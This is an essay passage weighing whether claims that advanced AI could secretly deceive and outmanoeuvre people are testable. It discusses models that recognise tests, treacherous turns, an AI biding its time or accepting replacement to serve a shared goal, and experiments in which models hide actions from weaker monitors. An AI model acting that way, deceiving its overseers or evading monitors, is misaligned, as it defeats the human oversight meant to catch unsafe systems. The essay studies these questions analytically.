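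Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. The first is that Bostrom's reasoning is absurd and Bostrom should drop or revise it. People routinely judge machines by how they have behaved so far, and this has worked fairly well. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's point, which is correct but impossible to live by, that we can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has.

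The second conclusion is that the reasoning is sound, and that people should be far more worried than even Bostrom seems to be. They should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing machine is waiting for its chance. They couldn't use the benefits to justify continuing, because an AI that helps people for years might still harm them later.

Danaher doesn't choose between the two. His dilemma fits a saying that Gwern explains in *One Man's Modus Ponens*: "One man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens". Two people can agree that if good behaviour is no evidence of safety, nobody should trust any AI. One accepts that good behaviour is no evidence and concludes that nobody should trust any AI. The other finds that conclusion absurd and decides that good behaviour must be evidence. Logic alone can't settle which of them is right. It requires only that each be at least as confident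 that nobody should trust any AI as that good behaviour is no evidence of safety.

But people don't have to treat every machine alike. Watson's engineers gave it no hidden aims and no way of telling when people were testing it. This judgement rests on knowledge of how they built Watson, which Watson couldn't fake by playing badly, though it may also rest partly on how Watson seems.

### Which conclusion has aged better?

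In 2015, machines that behaved well because they knew people were testing them existed only in thought experiments. Danaher thought such scenarios might show that people in the debate were using "an absurdly low modal standard", meaning that they gave great weight to mere possibilities. Leading models now often recognise tests, so at least that part of the scenario is real.

The comparison with Hume has also become less convincing. Being watched makes no difference to the sun, but a model that recognises tests might behave differently outside them. Whether it does is an ordinary factual question. Danaher's charge of absurdity is still a good answer to someone who distrusts a pocket calculator, but a poor one to someone who distrusts a leading AI model's test results.

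Bostrom's call for much more caution has therefore held up better, but only in a weaker form. He thought that an AI might realise it should deceive people and then, only a brief moment later, learn to hide that realisation. Researchers have often been able to read models' written suspicions that they were being tested, and have caught several models misbehaving. Suspecting a test isn't the same as planning to deceive, but people have had more than a moment to study the problem. They need better evidence than good test results before they trust a model that recognises tests, but that alone isn't a reason to stop working on systems that can't recognise them.

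### The coworker's cookies

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI, and none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that nothing anyone could observe in practice would show it to be wrong. They call the book's method closer to theology than science because it relies on parables and long chains of reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist.

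Much of their essay is about whether AI will have the wrong goals, but they also discuss the idea that an AI that seems friendly might be pretending. They compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. She could be, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence.

The suspicion that a coworker who brings cookies is a poisoner is implausible mostly because we already know that very few coworkers are. Suppose one in ten million is a poisoner, and poisoners are as likely as anyone else to bring cookies. After she brings them, the chance that she is a poisoner is still one in ten million. If poisoners were ten times as likely to bring cookies, the chance would still be only about one in a million. She is almost certainly harmless in both cases, but the cookies are not evidence of that.

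Nobody has experience of superintelligent AI, so people start with very different estimates of the risk. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, accepts that the arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but says this doesn't make them wrong. It adds that much depends on a person's starting estimate and whether they give more weight to theory or observation. Its author is optimistic that developers will solve the problem through repeated improvement.

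Two of Barnett and colleagues' complaints are hard to reconcile. They say the theory makes no testable predictions about present systems. They also say it would most naturally lead us to expect AI to be caught plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it doing this. If that counts against the theory, the theory is testable. Barnett and colleagues could reply that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever evidence goes against it. That would be a fair criticism of how the two men argue, but other people could still test the theory.

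### Why hasn't it happened already?

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people. A model with bad goals would therefore gain nothing by attacking now, so good behaviour today is only weak evidence that a model's goals are good.

This explains why there has been no open revolt, but it assumes the model can still achieve its goal if it waits. Suppose a model with a hidden goal expects its developer to replace it within six months. If its successor will have different goals, waiting gains it nothing, and it might as well try a plan with a 1% chance of success. It can wait if its successor will share its goal, and Bostrom even suggests that an AI might let people destroy it because it expects them to build another with a similar goal. Someone who thinks today's models are biding their time should therefore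 explain what those models expect to gain from waiting.

A reader of the Mechanize essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defended arguing from logic on the grounds that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader argued that if a person can already think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a more capable model might do it. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't establish how likely such deception is or whether it would work.

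*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) takes neither side. It examines the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and identifies conditions a formal model must meet to be useful for evaluating arguments for that hypothesis. The results raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't detect the processes involved, whether or not the danger is real. If so, the lack of evidence is little reassurance, but it also makes great confidence that disaster is coming hard to justify.

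### Can proponents say what would prove them wrong?

Proponents can reply that they are predicting who will win, even though they can't predict the moves. In chess, that prediction would have been wrong if people had regularly beaten Stockfish on equal terms. But no conflict between AI and human institutions has tested the prediction in a similar way, and if the AI won the first one, there might not be another.

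Proponents can also name things that no superintelligence could do. In his dialogue, Yudkowsky rules out faster-than-light travel, which shows that he doesn't treat intelligence as omnipotence. But this only partly answers Aaronson, because getting past any of the safeguards he listed wouldn't require an AI to break the laws of physics. To answer him fully, a proponent would have to name a practical safeguard that would hold against a given AI, and explain why it would hold.

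The most useful reply is that the danger depends on the size of the capability gap, so signs of it should appear gradually. Researchers could tell a model to hide a harmless but forbidden action from a weaker overseer, then repeat the test with larger gaps. This works even if the model has no secret goals, because the researchers tell it what to hide. If the share of actions the overseer missed rose from 10% to 20% and then 40%, that would support the argument, while a share that stayed near 10% would be evidence against it, unless the model was failing on purpose.

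Evidence of this kind can matter even if it doesn't refute anyone's view. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* objects that whenever critics rule out one route to disaster, someone proposes another, so no amount of evidence will ever be enough. A reply points out that even if a theory were unfalsifiable, evidence could still change how probable it is.

The 2026 break-ins show how small such a change can be. Suppose people who expect to be outmanoeuvred would have put the chance of such incidents that year at 30%, and people who don't would have put it at 20%. Someone who initially gave the first group a 10% chance of being right should raise that to about 14%.

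Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect gradual warnings to help much. They say that safety methods tested only before an AI can defeat people have to work the first time once it can. They compare raising such an AI to raising dragons, which will roast their owners once they are grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody can learn anything from how they grow up. They also point out that there are many stages between being powerless and being able to take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is hard to switch off but couldn't wipe out humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect people to find and correct many problems while AI is at a similar stage.

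Both sides could be partly right, because ability can grow smoothly while results change suddenly, as AI scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games did. Researchers who measured only completed plans would get little warning, so they should also measure how often models succeed at the individual steps.

Aaronson expects that before any AI succeeds in a plot to kill everyone, another will probably try and be very bad at it. One reader of *Wizards and prophets of AI* replied that developers would then patch that particular fault and carry on until an AI succeeded. After the 2026 break-ins, developers tightened their security and kept releasing more capable models. But those agents weren't trying to take over, so the incidents don't show how people would react to one that was.

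### What would count for and against it

These findings would support the claim that a far more capable agent could outmanoeuvre people undetected:

- Overseers with the same tools and help miss a growing share of hidden actions as the models they watch become more capable.
- Models get past safeguards by methods that experts hadn't thought of, and do so more often with each generation.
- Developers searching old records find that a model carried out a long plan while passing every test they gave it.
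- Models behave noticeably worse when they wrongly believe that nobody is watching.

These would count against it:

- Overseers helped by weaker AI keep catching about the same share of hidden actions, even as the gap widens.
- More capable models get past safeguards only by methods that experts had already listed.
- Researchers train secret goals into models, and other researchers find those goals just as easily in the most capable models as in weaker ones.
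- Several generations of models try to deceive people in real use, and they get no better at it.

Finding no hidden plots would be weaker evidence, because people would also find none if the plots were hidden well enough. Trials in which researchers know what a model is hiding avoid this problem, because the researchers can count what the overseers missed.

Both sides would learn more from such trials if they wrote down their forecasts first. If a proponent predicts that a new model will get past a certain monitor at least half the time, and a critic predicts one time in fifty, a result that matches one forecast will count against the other, and whoever made the wrong forecast can't easily claim afterwards to have expected that result.
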